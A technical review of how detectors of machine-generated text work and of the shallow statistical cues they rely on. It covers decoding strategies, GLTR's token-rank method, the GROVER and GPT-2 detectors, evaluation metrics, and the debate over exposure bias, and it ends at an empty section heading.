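# Shallow statistical cues learned by detectors of machine-generated text

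## How text detectors work and what makes a cue shallow

A detector of machine-generated text is a program that scores how likely it is that a language model, rather than a person, wrote a passage. *Detecting AI-Generated Text*, a survey by Fraser, Dawkins and Kiritchenko (2024), lists fraud, academic dishonesty and political propaganda among the things people hope to catch with detectors. In science, an analysis of 15 million PubMed abstracts estimated that 13.5% of the papers written in 2024 had some help from a language model (cited in Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026, *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*).

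Many detectors reach high accuracy on the data their builders test them on. Experiments since 2019 have shown that this accuracy often depends on shallow cues, which are features that have little to do with whether a text is coherent, true or well written. Examples include the share of very predictable words and the positions of line breaks. Most shallow cues arise from how a language model produces text or how someone put the dataset together.

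### From probabilities to words

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and GPT-2, the OpenAI model of 2019 on which researchers did much of the early detection work, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 of them. At each position the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. Write m for these probabilities. The probability of a whole text is then their product:

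P(x₁ … xₙ) = m(x₁) × m(x₂ | x₁) × … × m(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

A separate rule, the decoding strategy, uses the model's probabilities to pick a token. Once that token is added to the text, the model computes new probabilities for the next position. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) searched for the most probable continuation under GPT-2 and got text that repeated the same phrase over and over. For open-ended writing, most systems therefore draw tokens at random, and the strategies differ in how they adjust the probabilities before the draw.

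Let q(w) be the probability with which the decoder actually draws token w. Untruncated sampling leaves the model's odds alone:

q(w) = m(w)

Temperature sampling raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

q(w) = m(w)^(1/T) ÷ Σᵥ m(v)^(1/T)

A temperature of T = 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Below 1, probable tokens become more likely and improbable ones less likely, until near T = 0 the decoder always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding). Above 1, the probabilities become more even.

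Top-k and nucleus sampling both cut the list short. They keep a set S of tokens, give everything outside it a probability of zero, and rescale the rest:

q(w) = m(w) ÷ Σᵥ∈S m(v) if w is in S, and 0 otherwise

In top-k sampling, S contains the k most probable tokens. In nucleus sampling, also called top-p, S is the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

To see the difference, suppose the text so far is "The cat slept on the" and only five words in the model's vocabulary could come next.

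| Next word | Untruncated | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.450 | 0.631 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| sofa | 0.300 | 0.281 | 0.400 | 0.333 |
| floor | 0.150 | 0.070 | 0 | 0.167 |
| roof | 0.070 | 0.015 | 0 | 0 |
| moon | 0.030 | 0.003 | 0 | 0 |

The nucleus contains three words here because "mat" and "sofa" together reach only 0.75. Some papers instead require the total to be no greater than p, which would drop "floor" as well. If all five words had a probability of 0.2, the nucleus would grow to four words while top-k would still keep two. Holtzman and colleagues designed nucleus sampling because the number of sensible next words varies a great deal from one position to the next, so a fixed k is too small in some places and too large in others.

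### Three kinds of detector

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's report on the release of GPT-2, sorted detectors into three groups by complexity, and the division still applies.

The simplest detectors are classifiers on word counts. The program turns a text into a list of numbers, such as how often each word occurs, with less weight on words that occur in most documents (TF-IDF). Logistic regression then multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. A classifier that counts single words ignores their order, so it gives "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same score. The classical detectors in *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a benchmark of several detector families, use 22 hand-made features instead of counts of particular words, including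 comma density, average word length and the rate at which word pairs repeat.

Other detectors compute a fixed score from a language model's probabilities, without training on labelled examples. Most of these scores build on the surprisal of a token, −ln m(w), which is low for words to which the model assigns high probability. In the table, "mat" has a surprisal of 0.80 and "moon" 3.51. A text's perplexity is e raised to its average surprisal. The average surprisal of the next word is 1.30 under untruncated sampling, 1.12 under nucleus sampling and 0.96 under top-k. A detector that averages surprisal over a few hundred tokens can therefore distinguish a truncated generator from an untruncated one without using the words' meanings.

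Several well-known scores are refinements of this. GLTR uses the rank of each token in the model's list of predictions. DetectGPT makes small changes to a text and checks whether its probability drops, as it tends to for machine text. Binoculars uses two language models. It divides the text's surprisal under one model by the surprisal expected if the other model were choosing the words, and a low ratio counts as machine-like. If the two models were identical, the top-k generator in the example would get a ratio of 0.96 ÷ 1.30, or 0.74, and the untruncated one would get a ratio of 1.

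The literature calls these scores "zero-shot", but the term is slightly inaccurate. A score needs a threshold to become a decision, and Fraser and colleagues point out that setting the threshold in practice requires some labelled texts.

Fine-tuned networks make up the remaining group. Builders usually start with BERT or RoBERTa, networks already trained to fill in missing words in large bodies of text, and continue the training on passages labeled "human" or "machine". The network adjusts its weights to predict the labels, without anyone specifying the features. This is why these detectors are usually the most accurate on familiar data and also the hardest to explain. *DetectRL-X* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, still tests average log-probability and log-rank, two scores proposed as detectors in 2019, alongside fine-tuned networks.

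### Accuracy, AUROC and macro-F1

Accuracy is the share of texts that a detector labels correctly. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, guessing gives 50%. Accuracy also depends on the threshold, the score above which the detector labels a text as machine-generated. Suppose three machine texts get scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three human texts get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The detector labels four of the six correctly with a threshold of 0.5, and five with a threshold of 0.35.

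AUROC, often shortened to AUC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen machine text gets a higher machine score than a randomly chosen human text. The six texts form nine such pairs, and the machine text has the higher score in eight, so the AUROC is 0.89. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. Below 0.5, the detector tends to rank human texts as more machine-like. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) explains that a value near 0 also means the two classes are well separated, but with human texts getting the higher scores.

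AUROC's weakness is that it averages over thresholds that nobody would choose. A university that wants almost no false accusations needs to know how much machine text a detector catches when it flags, say, 1% of human essays. Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee (2025), in *Beyond Easy Wins*, argue that detectors with equal AUROC can differ greatly on this measure. Most detectors also lack a threshold that controls the rate of false accusations, a gap that *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) addresses.

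Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of a detector's F1 scores on the human and machine classes. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). For the machine class, precision is the share of texts labelled "machine" that are machine-generated, and recall is the share of machine-generated texts that get that label. A detector that labels every text "machine" on a balanced set has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1 for that class. Its F1 is therefore 0.667 for machine text and 0 for human text, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.333. Voznyuk and Grabovoy treat this score as a sign that a detector has completely collapsed.

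### Shortcuts

All three measures miss a problem known in the wider study of neural networks as shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails when the testing conditions change. Its toy example is a network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learns the positions and ignores the shapes. New pictures with the same arrangement do not reveal this, because position and shape still give the same answer. When position no longer matches category, accuracy falls to chance.

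One network detected pneumonia on X-ray scans from several hospitals but did poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, and this helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases. In one dataset, BERT picked the right line of argument more often than chance because the word "not" was a good predictor of the answer. Geirhos and colleagues explain such results partly by how classifiers learn. Training reinforces any feature that separates the classes, and once a network has learned an easy one, the usual loss function does little to make it learn others. More data of the same kind seldom helps, because it contains the same easy feature.

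A shallow cue is the equivalent in text detection. It predicts "human" or "machine" in the training data, a program can measure it without understanding the text, and it stops predicting the label when the data change. Everyone agrees that shape is the right basis for an answer with stars and moons, but there is no such agreement for text. A statistical fingerprint present in all machine writing would be a good basis for a detector, even if it had little to do with meaning. Researchers therefore have to measure whether a cue fails and how large a change makes it fail. They usually do this by testing transfer, which is accuracy on text from a decoder, model or subject that was absent from the training data.

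### Where the cues come from

Some cues come from truncation by the decoder. In the table, the top-k generator never writes "floor", "roof" or "moon", though a person occasionally would. Over a few hundred tokens, the absence of such rare words becomes a clear signal. The signal comes from the decoding setting rather than the model, so a user can remove it by raising k.

The model's own errors leave cues even when the decoder cuts nothing. If people write "moon" in that sentence once in a thousand times, the model's 0.03 is thirty times too high. Holtzman and colleagues describe an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of individually improbable tokens that together receive too much probability. If 3% of draws land on such a token, a passage of 200 tokens contains about six of them. They also found the opposite kind of error, in which each repetition of a phrase makes the model rate another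 repetition as more probable. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, trace some errors to the softmax bottleneck. The final layer computes tens of thousands of probabilities from a much shorter list of numbers, so it cannot represent every pattern of odds. They also proved that cutting off tokens below a suitable threshold can guarantee that every token drawn could really occur. Truncation therefore removes one set of cues but introduces another.

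A third source is the writing style that models acquire in training, especially in instruction tuning, which teaches a model that only continues text to follow requests. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), researchers had three models revise human essay drafts. The models used 57 to 90% more adjectives than the drafts and 40 to 60% fewer pronouns, whereas people revising their own work typically changed any part of speech by less than 5%. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that news text from 2025 instruction-tuned models had less varied vocabulary and grammar than news text from older models or human journalists. Base models, which have not been instruction-tuned, can write more like people. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a Llama 3.1 base model matched human stylistic variation best overall.

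Style also affects the probability scores, so the sources partly overlap. In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026), instruction tuning significantly widened the gap in surprisal between human and model text in 18 to 20 of 22 combinations of model family and dataset. Low average surprisal may therefore come from the decoder, the tuning or both.

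Finally, pipeline artifacts come from how a text was collected and processed, not from who wrote it. Researchers usually scrape human documents or convert them from other formats, which carries over the original line breaks and typographic quotation marks. Machine documents come from a model's interface as clean blocks of text. Voznyuk and Grabovoy call such cues spurious by construction and distinguish them from stylistic differences, which are legitimate evidence of origin even though they can also reverse from one setting to another. A simple check is to give all the documents the same formatting and see whether the detector still works.

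A shallow cue can be a valid sign that a machine wrote a text. If a generator draws only from its forty most probable tokens, the absence of rare words is good evidence that a machine wrote the text. But the cue carries no information about quality, meaning how good human readers judge the text to be. Adding line breaks can change a detector's score without changing a word. Truncation can even improve a text while leaving the statistical trace that a detector measures. Holtzman and colleagues found that top-k sampling gives considerably better text than untruncated sampling.

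Shallow cues also matter for training because researchers have used detectors as discriminators, whose scores reward a text generator. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019) describes this approach as promising. If the score depends on shallow cues, the generator can earn the reward by changing those cues, even if its writing doesn't improve.

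## GLTR: detecting generated text by token rank

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) presented a detector that looks for the traces truncation leaves in a text. GLTR, short for Giant Language model Test Room, is a web tool that colours each word according to how highly a language model ranks it. It was meant to let readers without technical training judge where a text came from. The demo had 30,000 page views in its first month.

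GLTR assumes that text generators draw too often from the head of the distribution, the tokens that the model rates most probable. Greedy decoding, top-k sampling and low temperatures favour the head, and developers use them because they make the output more fluent. Gehrmann and colleagues argue that systems which fill in templates implicitly have the same bias. If they are right, generated text contains fewer improbable words than human text, and GLTR can use a language model to count them.

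GLTR can score text with a model other than the one that wrote it. The public version offered two scoring models, the smallest GPT-2 and BERT. GPT-2 predicts each word from the words before it. For BERT, the tool hides one word at a time and supplies up to 30 words on either side.

### Three tests on every word

At each position, GLTR computes three numbers from the scoring model's probabilities m, where x is the token that actually appears in the text:

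probability = m(x)

rank = 1 + the number of tokens w with m(w) > m(x)

entropy = −Σ m(w) ln m(w)

In the earlier example, "The cat slept on the", the next word "floor" has a probability of 0.15 and a rank of 3, and the entropy is 1.30. The word "moon" has a probability of 0.03 and a rank of 5, but the entropy is still 1.30 because it depends only on the model's predictions, not on the word that follows.

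Probability and rank both test whether a word came from the top of the model's list of predictions, but they can give different impressions. A word with a probability of 0.04 may rank first where hundreds of words would fit, or a distant second where another word has a probability of 0.95. Entropy measures how predictable the next word is from the text so far, and repetitive or formulaic writing makes it easier to predict.

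Entropy has been the least stable of these measures. Gehrmann and colleagues associate generated text with low entropy, but note that a 2008 study by Lavergne, Urvoy and Yvon found the opposite. They attribute the change to better language models. The direction has also varied since then. *Training-free LLM-generated Text Detection by Mining Token Probability Sequences* (2024) reports average AUROCs of 0.75 for log-rank, 0.71 for likelihood and 0.48 for entropy on text from twelve models. Entropy scored 0.61 on GPT-2 text and 0.14 on Llama 3 text, so it separated Llama 3 text from human writing quite well, but with the ranking reversed.

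GLTR's main display uses rank. By default it colours a word as follows:

| Rank in the model's predictions | Colour |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Green |
| 11 to 100 | Yellow |
| 101 to 1,000 | Red |
| Above 1,000 | Purple |

Human text is mostly green as well. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) reports that human-chosen tokens have a median rank of 1 to 2 but a mean rank of 50 to 155, because a few words rank extremely low. A reader of the display therefore has to look for red and purple. In one demonstration, the largest GPT-2's continuation of a made-up news story about unicorns had no purple words and very few red ones, whereas a *New York Times* article and a scientific abstract had many more of both.

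### Validation on six sources

To test the measures, Gehrmann and colleagues collected 50 articles from each of three machine sources and three human sources. Two of the machine sources used the largest GPT-2 model, one with a temperature of 0.7 and the other with top-k sampling at k = 40. The third was Heliograf, the *Washington Post*'s automated system for reporting local sports results and races for governor. The human texts were children's books, *New York Times* articles and abstracts from *Nature* and *Science*.

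The GLTR paper reports results for logistic regression classifiers trained on four of the sources, two human and two machine, and tested on the remaining two. There are nine such splits. With GPT-2 as the scoring model, a classifier that used the share of words in each of four rank buckets had an average AUC of 0.87, and one that used only the average probability of a word had 0.71. A bag-of-words baseline, which used word counts, had 0.63. With BERT as the scoring model, the AUCs were slightly lower, at 0.85 for the buckets and 0.70 for average probability.

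The results for average probability also varied far more between splits (±0.25) than those for the buckets (±0.07). On some pairs of sources, average probability was probably close to useless. One likely reason is that an average mixes the many predictable words with the few surprising ones, while the buckets separate them. Words outside GPT-2's top 100 predictions were 2.41 times as frequent in the human texts as in the machine texts. For BERT, the ratio was 1.67.

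The tests are small, with 100 articles in each test set, and in three of the nine splits every machine text in the test set came from Heliograf rather than GPT-2. Both GPT-2 sources used settings that favour probable words, so the validation doesn't show how well GLTR would detect text produced by untruncated sampling. Gehrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on biased sampling, but add that forcing the generator to pick improbable words would make the text less coherent, and so perhaps easier for people to spot.

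### How far a ratio of 2.4 goes

A frequency difference this large can distinguish human text from machine text well. Suppose 12% of the tokens in human text are outside the top 100, compared with 5% in machine text. These rates are invented, but their ratio is close to the measured one. A 200-token passage would then contain an average of 24 such tokens if a person wrote it and 10 if a machine did.

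A simple detector could count them and answer "human" when there are 17 or more. If each token is an independent draw at the given rate, the counts follow a binomial distribution:

P(human text has 16 or fewer) = 4.6%

P(machine text has 17 or more) = 2.4%

With equal numbers of human and machine texts, the detector is wrong about 3.5% of the time, without using word meanings. Its accuracy depends heavily on passage length. For passages of 50 tokens, the expected counts are 6 and 2.5, and even the best threshold is wrong about 19% of the time.

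Improbable words come in clusters, so they are not independent of one another. A technical paragraph may contain a dozen and the next paragraph none. Counts therefore vary more than the binomial formula implies, and the true error is higher.

Differences between kinds of human writing are a bigger problem. Suppose people writing in a plain style use words outside the top 100 only 8% of the time. They still use such words more often than the machine does, but the same threshold would label about 57% of their texts as machine-generated. The results of this kind of detector therefore depend at least as much on the human texts used to set the threshold as on the generator.

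### The student study

Gehrmann and colleagues also tested whether the colours help people spot generated text. They recruited 35 students from a university class on language processing. Each student judged five texts without the colours and then five with them, and had 90 seconds to decide which were real. Each round had two texts from GPT-2 at temperature 0.7, one from Heliograf and two from the *New York Times*. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 72.3%.

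Without the colours, the students judged 56% of the texts to be real when only 40% were. They judged Heliograf's texts to be real more often than GPT-2's (68.6% against 51.4%). Three of the five texts in each round were machine-generated, so a student who always answered "fake" would have scored 60%, which is better than the unaided students did. The gain from the colours also looks smaller against this baseline than against 50%.

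The bigger weakness is that the round with the colours always came second, after a short tutorial that explained them and showed an example. The researchers assigned texts to the two rounds at random, which rules out easier texts as the explanation, but doesn't separate the effect of the colours from that of the tutorial or of practice. Practice can matter in this task. Fraser and colleagues cite a study in which teachers of English as a second language improved from 61% to 67% with minimal exposure and self-training. A control group that had the tutorial and a second round without colours would have isolated the effect of the colours.

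Some patterns the students noticed had little to do with rank. GPT-2 kept repeating the name Pérez where a person would have switched to "he", and Heliograf's sentences all had a similar structure. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, GLTR makes it much easier to flag a text as very likely synthetic than to be confident that it isn't. This fits the way the display works, since a page of green is suspicious, but a few purple words could equally come from a person, a quotation or a generator with a high temperature.

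### A re-test against web text

Ippolito and colleagues retested the rank histogram and got a very different result. They generated text with the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 and used the same model to compute the ranks. Their human-written excerpts came from the distribution of web text that GPT-2 was trained on, so a classifier couldn't succeed just by relying on differences in genre. Each excerpt was 192 tokens long.

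With four rank buckets, logistic regression got an AUC of 0.52 on top-k text (k = 40), 0.56 on nucleus text (p = 0.96) and 0.55 on untruncated text, barely better than guessing. With 50 buckets of about 1,000 ranks each, the AUC on top-k text rose to 0.76, but the other two hardly changed. Counting words, the weakest method in the GLTR validation, reached 0.87 on the same top-k text.

They attribute the gap between 0.87 and their own four-bucket results to the choice of human texts. GPT-2 was trained on popular web pages, so children's books and scientific abstracts probably contain more words that it ranks low. The GLTR team also chose recent publications to minimise overlap with GPT-2's training data, which is sensible but may widen the difference further. If they are right, the 0.87 is partly due to how different the human texts were from GPT-2's usual material.

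Later data support the idea that the source of the human text matters. In *To Burst or Not to Burst*, Sasse, Sarioglu Kayi and colleagues (2024) had LLaMA-13B and its chat-tuned version, Vicuna-13B, continue the openings of texts from six collections. They trained logistic regression on GLTR's rank buckets to tell the continuations from the originals. In the table, the second column gives the share of tokens in the original human texts that fell outside LLaMA's 40 most probable, and the other columns give F1 scores.

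| Human source | Outside LLaMA's top 40 | LLaMA, k = 40 | LLaMA, p = 0.99 | Vicuna, k = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 5% | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Wikipedia | 5% | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 5% | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| arXiv | 9% | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Books (PG-19) | 11% | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| Twitter | 20% | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.95 |

Labelling every text "machine" would already give an F1 score of 0.667, so the lowest scores indicate little or no detection. With the same model and k, the buckets range from useless on Stack Exchange to fairly accurate on books. Whether a collection was in the training data doesn't explain this by itself, since LLaMA had trained on arXiv and books as well as on Wikipedia and Stack Exchange. The human text in the three easiest collections contains more low-ranked words. Vicuna remained easier to detect even at p = 0.99, with F1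 scores between 0.82 and 0.94. Truncation removes very little at that setting, so most of the rank signal there presumably comes from chat tuning.

Still, the human texts can't fully explain the re-test result. With k = 40, the generator never picks a token ranked below 40th. Ippolito and colleagues computed ranks with the generating model, so machine text should have had no tokens in the bucket for those ranked below 100th, provided that the model was given the same preceding words when ranking as when generating. If even 5% of human tokens fall in that bucket, a 192-token excerpt has about ten of them on average, and fewer than one human excerpt in 10,000 has none. A detector using the four buckets should then have had an AUC close to 1, but the reported AUC was 0.52.

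Other work with the same kind of human text also got better results. Bahri, Metzler and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality*, trained a four-bucket classifier on GPT-2's output and web text from the same public dataset, and it was 75% accurate. They used longer documents and a larger scoring model, and their machine texts came from four sizes of GPT-2 with two sampling methods each. Accuracy may have differed sharply between the two methods, since a detector that caught every top-k text, missed every untruncated one and never flagged human text would also score 75%. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* reports 83 to 85% accuracy for a threshold on total probability against top-k text, where Ippolito and colleagues got 61% with a version of the same method. Their shorter excerpts explain some of the gap, but their results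 for top-k text probably still understate how well token probabilities can detect it, even if they are right about GLTR's human sources.

It is also unclear whether the two teams used the same histogram. Gehrmann and colleagues say their four buckets match the colours, with boundaries at ranks 10, 100 and 1,000, and Bahri and colleagues used those boundaries too. Ippolito and colleagues describe GLTR's buckets as rank 1, ranks 2 to 5, ranks 6 to 100 and ranks above 100. The GLTR paper gives a separate statistic for words that were the model's top prediction, which fits the buckets Ippolito and colleagues describe better than it fits the colours.

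### Token rank after GPT-2

Apart from Heliograf, every generator in GLTR's tests and in the re-test was a version of GPT-2. The rank signal has survived in some newer models, although Ippolito and colleagues doubted that the colour-coding would keep working as generators improved. *Is ChatGPT Involved in Texts?* (2023) includes samples of ChatGPT's writing in the GLTR display, and the text ChatGPT wrote from scratch visibly favours top-ranked words. Human text that ChatGPT had only polished was hard to distinguish from the original.

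GLTR does less well on text from unfamiliar domains. *DeTeCtive* (2024) reports results for GLTR on the Deepfake benchmark. When the training and test texts came from the same domain and the same model, GLTR correctly identified 91% of the human texts and 84% of the machine texts. On domains missing from the training data, it identified 97% of the machine texts but only 16% of the human ones, as one would expect from a threshold fitted to a different kind of human writing. GLTR's accuracy also depends on the scoring model. In *Deepfake Text Detection* (2022), GLTR did well with BERT but poorly with GPT-2 on two datasets, one of them written by GPT-3.

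Some evidence suggests that token rank is partly related to text quality. Bahri and colleagues applied their four-bucket classifier to ordinary web pages and had two people rate the language of 105 of them. Pages with a lower machine score tended to get better ratings, with a correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.50 for a classifier trained to recognise spam. They chose pages from the two extremes and the middle of the score range, which makes the correlation look stronger than it would in a random sample. The worst pages included unintelligible text, and nobody had written them to score well on this classifier.

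Later detectors also score text by its token ranks or probabilities, but calculate the score differently. Log-rank averages the logarithm of each token's rank, *DetectLLM* (2023) combines log-rank with likelihood, and Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars compare a text's probability with the probability expected under a model. Because a histogram discards word order, *STADEE* (Chen and Liu, 2023) instead trains a small network on the whole sequence of ranks and probabilities. Accuracy still depends on how the text was decoded. In the *DetectLLM* experiments, log-rank detected text from two models almost perfectly at a temperature of 0.5, but did less well at higher temperatures. Most of the signal still seems to come from the improbable words that GLTR coloured red and purple. In *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026), likelihood, log-rank and Fast-DetectGPT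 all became more accurate when computed only on low-probability tokens.

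## The detectors built for GROVER and GPT-2 in 2019

GLTR measures a statistic its designers chose in advance. Other teams in 2019 instead fine-tuned neural networks, which were often far more accurate than GLTR's rank counts. Most of the evidence about which cues these networks rely on comes from the conditions under which they fail.

### GROVER as generator and detector

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, built a news generator called GROVER to study how convincing machine-written disinformation could be and how well software could detect it. GROVER has the same architecture as GPT-2 and comes in three sizes, Base (124 million parameters), Large (355 million) and Mega (1.5 billion). It was trained on 120 gigabytes of news articles, each divided into a web domain, a date, authors, a headline and a body. Given some of these fields, it can write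 the others. For example, a user can supply an invented headline, a date and a real newspaper's domain, and GROVER will write a matching article.

Crowd workers rated 100 articles of each kind on a scale from 1 to 3. GROVER's news articles scored lower than human ones, but its rewrites of propaganda scored 2.42 for overall trustworthiness, compared with 2.19 for the human originals. The workers judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, so their scores mostly reflect style. A detector that catches these rewrites therefore can't be relying on poor style in the ordinary sense.

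Zellers and colleagues made a detector by adding a special token at the end of each article and training GROVER to output "human" or "machine" from its internal state at that point. They trained it on 5,000 human and 5,000 generated articles and tested it on a further 8,000. They kept the training set small because a platform that has just blocked a new propaganda site would have plenty of real news to learn from, but few examples of the site's generated articles.

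"Defending Against Neural Fake News", the paper that introduced GROVER, tests detectors in two ways. In the unpaired test, the detector labels one article at a time. In the paired test, it compares a human-written and a machine-written article with the same metadata, and must rate the machine-written one as more likely to be machine-written. Like AUROC, the paired test needs no threshold, but it also holds the headline and source constant.

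The table gives unpaired accuracy for detectors of several sizes. The team tried six values of p between 0.9 and 1 for each combination of detector and generator, and reported the value that made detection hardest on a validation set.

| Detector | Parameters | Text by Mega | Text by Large | Text by Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover-Mega | 1.5 billion | 91.6% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Grover-Large | 355 million | 79.5% | 91.0% | 98.7% |
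| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% | 77.2% | 88.0% |
| BERT-Large | 340 million | 68.0% | 78.9% | 93.7% |
| Grover-Base | 124 million | 71.3% | 79.4% | 90.0% |
| BERT-Base | 110 million | 67.2% | 75.0% | 82.0% |
| FastText | 11 million | 63.8% | 65.4% | 70.0% |

FastText counts words and short word sequences. It scored 63.8% in the unpaired test, which shows that Mega's choice of words is a relatively weak cue when p is set to make detection hard. In the paired test on Mega's text, FastText scored 73.0% and Grover-Mega 98.8%. The detectors were therefore better at ranking articles than at labelling them, which suggests that much of the unpaired error came from setting the threshold.

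Zellers and colleagues conclude that the best defence against GROVER is GROVER itself. The gap in accuracy between Grover-Mega (91.6%) and BERT-Large (68.0%) overstates GROVER's advantage, because Grover-Mega is more than four times as large. When detectors of similar size are compared on text generated by Grover-Mega, GROVER leads BERT by 11.5 points for the larger pair and 4.1 points for the smaller. In the paired test on text generated by Grover-Large, BERT-Base (90.9%) did slightly better than Grover-Base (88.5%).

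Grover-Mega also had an unusual advantage in detecting its own text. The detector started from a copy of the model saved after 700,000 training steps, and the generator was the same model after 800,000. The team used the earlier copy to reduce the overlap between detector and generator, but the two still shared most of their training. Someone defending against an unknown generator wouldn't have an earlier copy of it.

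A further experiment came closer to that situation by giving the detector only a few of Mega's articles to learn from. Its accuracy stayed around 50%. When the team filled the rest of the machine-written half of the training set with articles by Grover-Large, accuracy rose to about 78% with 16 to 256 Mega articles. The signal therefore partly carries over from a smaller model of the same family. In a footnote, Zellers and colleagues report that GROVER, trained only on its own news, labelled 96% of news articles by the largest GPT-2 as fake. That figure covers only machine text, so it doesn't measure how often the detector would have flagged human articles.

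### Drift and the missing tail

Zellers and colleagues attribute the detector's success to two opposing traces in the generated text. The first comes from exposure bias. A language model is trained to predict the next word of human-written text, but when it generates text, it has to continue its own output, which may contain mistakes that never appeared in the training data. According to this theory, each odd word makes the text less like the training data, which makes another odd word more likely.

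To look for this drift, they measured Grover-Mega's perplexity at each position in an article. If GROVER's probabilities matched human writing exactly, human articles and untruncated GROVER articles would have the same average perplexity. The generated articles had higher perplexity, and the gap grew with length. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.96 lowered the perplexity and limited its growth.

But truncation leaves the other trace. A nucleus-sampled text contains no token from outside the nucleus, while a human text of any length almost certainly contains some. If each human token has a probability p of falling inside the nucleus, the chance that all n tokens do so is:

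P(no token in the tail) = pⁿ

For p = 0.96, this gives 0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.017 for a text of 100 tokens and 0.96⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ for one of 500. A single word from the tail shows that the text didn't come from that generator at that setting.

The formula assumes that a human token falls inside the nucleus with probability exactly p, whatever words came before it. This is true only if people choose words with the model's own probabilities and the nucleus always contains exactly p of the total. The nucleus usually contains more. In the earlier example with the cat, the nucleus for p = 0.8 held three words with a combined probability of 0.9. Where the model gives one word a probability of 0.99, a nucleus for p = 0.96 contains that word alone and leaves out only 1%. People who write plainly may also use fewer tail words than the model expects. The result is sensitive to the rate:

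| Chance that a human token is inside the nucleus | All of 100 tokens | All of 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 1.7% | 1.4 in a billion |
| 0.98 | 13% | 4 in 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 0.7% |

Even in the last row, fewer than 1% of 500-token human articles would have no tail words. The argument therefore holds for long texts even if its assumption is fairly far off, but it doesn't for short ones.

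To use the missing tail, a detector must estimate which words the generator would have cut. Zellers and colleagues suggest that GROVER does this well because its probabilities are so close to the generator's. BERT predicts words from the context on both sides and gives different probabilities, so it has more difficulty locating the missing tail.

If this account is right, an intermediate amount of truncation should also be hardest to detect, because the drift is visible when p is near 1 and the missing tail is large when p is low. On Mega's text, detection was hardest for p between about 0.94 and 0.98, depending on the detector. The hardest value was considerably lower for BERT-Large than for Grover-Large, which would be expected if a larger missing tail gave BERT little extra information.

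These results support the explanation only indirectly. A better test would replace the rare words in human articles and check whether the detector's labels change. The detector also seems to use only part of the available signal. A program with the generator's exact probabilities could label long articles almost perfectly by looking for a single token outside the nucleus, whereas Grover-Mega mislabeled about one article in twelve. More training examples raised its accuracy to as much as 98%.

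Zellers and colleagues acknowledge that their detectors mainly use distributional features rather than evidence about whether a story is true. They note that automated systems also write truthful news from templates, so a machine-written story is not necessarily fake.

### Does the text really get worse with length?

The claim about exposure bias is more contested than the claim about truncation. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested it by having a language model continue openings written by people and openings it had generated itself. If mistakes accumulate, the continuations of human openings should be better, and the gap should widen as the openings get longer.

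The main model was a transformer trained on Wikipedia. Crowd workers rated the quality of 20-token continuations from 0 to 5. After openings of 20 tokens, continuations of human text scored 3.74 and continuations of the model's own text scored 3.72. After openings of 60 tokens, the scores were 3.61 and 3.59. Ratings of how well the continuation fitted its context differed by about 3%, and this gap didn't clearly grow with length either.

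Automatic measures gave similar results. One of them, BLEU, scores a text by how many of its word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. Switching from the model's openings to human ones changed the BLEU score by less than 1%. When He and colleagues shuffled the words of a human opening, the damage was 6 to 10%, but it shrank as the model went on writing. They call this self-recovery and suggest that it prevents small errors from accumulating.

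The experiment by He and colleagues doesn't rule out the drift that Zellers and colleagues measured. Its openings were at most 60 tokens long in the main tests and about 100 in extra tests, whereas GROVER's articles had up to 1,024 tokens. The two groups also measured different things. A text may become statistically less typical over hundreds of tokens without any passage in it looking worse to a reader. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are only proxies, since a model that ignored all previous words would pass the test while writing nonsense.

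A detector can exploit a slow statistical drift even if readers don't notice it. The higher perplexity of text sampled without truncation is therefore a usable cue, whether or not exposure bias makes the writing much worse.

### Word counts and probability thresholds for GPT-2

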